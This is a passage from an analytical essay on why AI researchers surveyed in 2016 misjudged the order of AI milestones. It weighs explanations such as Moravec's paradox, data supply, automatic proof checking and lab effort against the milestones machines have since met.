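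Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. AI developers use at least as much computation to train their leading models, and much more data. If people are still better at something, their brains must be using better methods. Erdil expects this advantage to be largest for skills that are ancient and important for survival, such as seeing and handling objects.

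Erdil also suggests that people misjudge such skills because they call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than the average person. A leading mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. As a rough rule, then, the tasks on which equally trained people differ most should be automated first.

In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that mathematics, programming, novels and music would come before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. So far the prediction has held up for mathematics and programming, but less clearly for novels. Running doesn't fit the rule, because machines managed a 5 km run before a bestseller, even though a champion runs that distance only about twice as fast as an ordinary jogger and very few writers ever produce a bestseller.

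### What people expect AI to find hard

Psychological experiments support part of the explanation that experts judged how hard a task would be for AI by how hard it is for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT's success on a problem did not correlate with how many people could solve it.

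Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. They expected both to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. So they allowed for a machine being different from a person, but not enough. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

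Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI and saw the result each time. The AI was better on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones, but 34% of participants still ended up choosing it for both types. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or other humanlike features, the share fell to 15%.

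People also assume that an AI that is good at one thing will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people guessing from a model's right and wrong answers where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, stronger models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' abilities didn't match people's expectations.

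None of these experiments tested leading AI researchers, who know far more than typical participants about how such systems work. Alexander argues that expertise helped the survey's respondents less than one might think. Many had built a vision program or a robot arm but had perhaps never considered most of the tasks in the survey. He thinks they chose numbers to suit how hard a task sounded. If so, human difficulty would have influenced their forecasts indirectly, since tasks that are hard for people usually sound hard.

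### Extending the research of 2016

The survey went out two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when reinforcement learning on games was one of the most exciting areas in AI. Four of the first six milestones in the predicted order are games. The other two are laundry and learned sorting, and learned sorting was a fashionable research problem at the time. Large language models did not exist yet, and programs that generated text usually became incoherent within a few sentences. A researcher who extrapolated from the research of 2016 would have put Angry Birds and StarCraft ahead of the school essay.

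The later surveys fit this explanation, because writing bestsellers, essays and simple code moved earlier in the expected order as language models improved. This shift is weaker evidence than it seems, because some respondents in 2023 must have known that machines could already write essays and simple code.

Respondents also placed unfamiliar games and Go with limited practice late in the order, which is more cautious than a simple extrapolation from AlphaGo's success would be. The laundry milestone is a bigger problem for the explanation, because no robot in 2016 was making progress comparable to AlphaGo's.

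According to Grace and colleagues, 67% of respondents in 2016 said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. That experience might have made them optimistic about AI generally, but it does little to explain the misordering, because most of the milestones each respondent was asked about would have been outside their own area.

### Data and practice

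Language models learned from text people had already put on the web, while robot makers had to record almost every example of laundry folding themselves. This difference in the supply of data explains why AI could write essays and Python code and transcribe speech before it could fold laundry. It may also explain why machines translate widely spoken languages well and languages with few speakers badly.

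*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats data as a separate factor from Moravec's paradox. Its other two factors are tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't fully put into words, and how much better the brain's methods are than a neural network's. The milestones don't help much to tell these factors apart. Laundry, for example, depends on sight and touch, which evolved long ago, but it is also hard to describe in words and there is little data on it, so nearly all of the factors could explain its late arrival.

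Poker, running and the Putnam are more informative, because machines learned them largely from their own attempts and did not need a huge stock of human examples. The availability of data therefore explains the order better if data includes practice that a machine can generate. But on that explanation, Angry Birds should also have come early, since a lab could have generated unlimited practice.

A lack of data can't explain the wait for a bestseller either, since developers have had millions of novels to train on.

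### Answers that a program can check

Programs learn much more from practice when they get immediate feedback on whether each attempt was good. A poker program can count the chips it has won, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such checks may be what limits AI reasoning. A model can write millions of legal arguments, but it has no immediate way to check which ones are good.

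This is the best explanation for why AI reached the Putnam milestone early, which was the researchers' largest error. It also explains why the theorem milestone is only partly met. A program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. In January 2026 Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The proofs that came later that year count against that view, at least in mathematics, but they fit his suggestion about checking.

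Folding is harder to check because, although a camera can show that a shirt is flat, a person or another trained network has to judge whether the fold is good enough for a shop. Each attempt also takes minutes and uses a real shirt that has to be unfolded afterwards, so a robot can't make millions of attempts in an afternoon.

Automatic checking does not explain the timing of two important milestones. Angry Birds has a clear score for a program to learn from, yet it did not come early. School essays have no such score, but ChatGPT wrote good ones after learning from ordinary text and people's rankings of its answers. A task can apparently come early without automatic checks if there are enough good examples to imitate.

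### One system for many tasks

If the researchers pictured a separate system for each milestone, they had no reason to expect so many text milestones to arrive together, as happened with ChatGPT.

But generality does not explain why that group of milestones came before others. Someone who knew in 2016 that one system would soon do many tasks would still have had to guess which ones. Participants in the experiments on mental models would probably have expected such a system to be good at everything, but the first ones were very good at discussing physical tasks, such as folding laundry, and had no way to perform them.

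This explanation also fits poorly outside text. Poker came first through a specialised program, and most of the progress in running came from specialised robots and training methods. The best folding robots do start from general models of images and text, but they are still slower than people.

### Effort and money

Labs worked harder on some tasks than on others. They put enormous resources into programming and mathematics, partly because businesses pay for code and olympiad medals attract attention. They had much less reason to work on five of the milestones as worded: Angry Birds, StarCraft from video, Go with limited practice, translation learned from subtitled films, and learned sorting. Leaving out these five raises the concordance from 57% to 63%.

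That is a modest improvement, and it comes from choosing the five after seeing the results. But of the seven explanations, only neglect fits the long delay of Angry Birds well without also predicting delays for similar tasks that machines did early.

Neglect doesn't explain why laundry and telephone banking came later than expected. Laundry has attracted plenty of investment, and banks would save a great deal by automating calls. Newell's history suggests that the effects of effort and difficulty are also hard to separate, because researchers tend to work on tasks that already suit their methods. Labs may have put so much effort into mathematics because it had begun to look easy.

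### Specialists in other fields

Specialists often forecast technology badly, including AI. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy technology costs against actual costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models.

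This kind of error affects dates more than order. If experts are equally pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, they can still be right about which will become cheap first. They get the order wrong only when they misjudge some technologies more than others.

Specialist knowledge could produce errors of that kind. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites an analysis of two large Delphi studies from the 1990s, one German and one Austrian, in which experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a subject were more optimistic than those who knew somewhat less. If experts had mostly forecast the milestones they were enthusiastic about, the predicted order might have reflected who answered each question. The survey largely prevented this by assigning questions at random. AI researchers were also unusually pessimistic about the automation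 of their own job, the subject they knew best.

*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports that experts in general did no better than trainees at predicting which experiments other laboratories would reproduce, and that researchers more familiar with a study were more overconfident. A possible reason is that experts take the "inside view", concentrating on the details of the case. The "outside view" starts from how similar cases have turned out, and usually gives better forecasts.

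For laundry, the inside view is a list of apparently simple steps, such as finding a corner, gripping it and folding. The outside view would have included the household robots that experts had been expecting since 1964, which would have suggested a much later date. But for mathematics, the outside view would have made the forecast worse. Simon and Newell had expected a computer to prove an important theorem by 1967, and almost 50 years of disappointment after that seemed a good reason to expect a long wait.

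### What the researchers could have used in 2016

Moravec's paradox had been in print for 28 years when the survey went out. A respondent who applied it by moving laundry, Lego and running to the end of the researchers' order would have raised the concordance from 57% to 61%. Moving the Putnam and theorems to the front as well would have brought it back down to 59%, because poker, code, essays and several other tasks came before mathematics. If theorems count as met in 2026, making both changes would have raised the concordance from 54% to 62%.

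Researchers could also have concluded that mathematics might come early, because computers can check proofs. Proof checkers had existed for decades, and mathematicians had used one to verify the four-colour theorem in 2005. AlphaGo had just shown how much a program could learn from a clear signal of success, which a proof checker could provide. The median forecast of 43.4 years for theorems suggests that few respondents reasoned this way, or that they doubted the approach would work without some further discovery.

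At the time of the survey, experts could have foreseen only part of the role data would play. Speech and image recognition had recently improved thanks to large collections of labelled examples, and it was clear that robots had nothing comparable. It was much harder to foresee that training a system to predict the next word of ordinary web pages would enable it to write history essays. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, a year after the survey, so the idea that one such system would do many of the tasks is mostly hindsight.

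Respondents could have known about the lack of effort on Angry Birds. But the survey asked only about feasibility, so a respondent who gave a late date for that reason would have been answering a different question.
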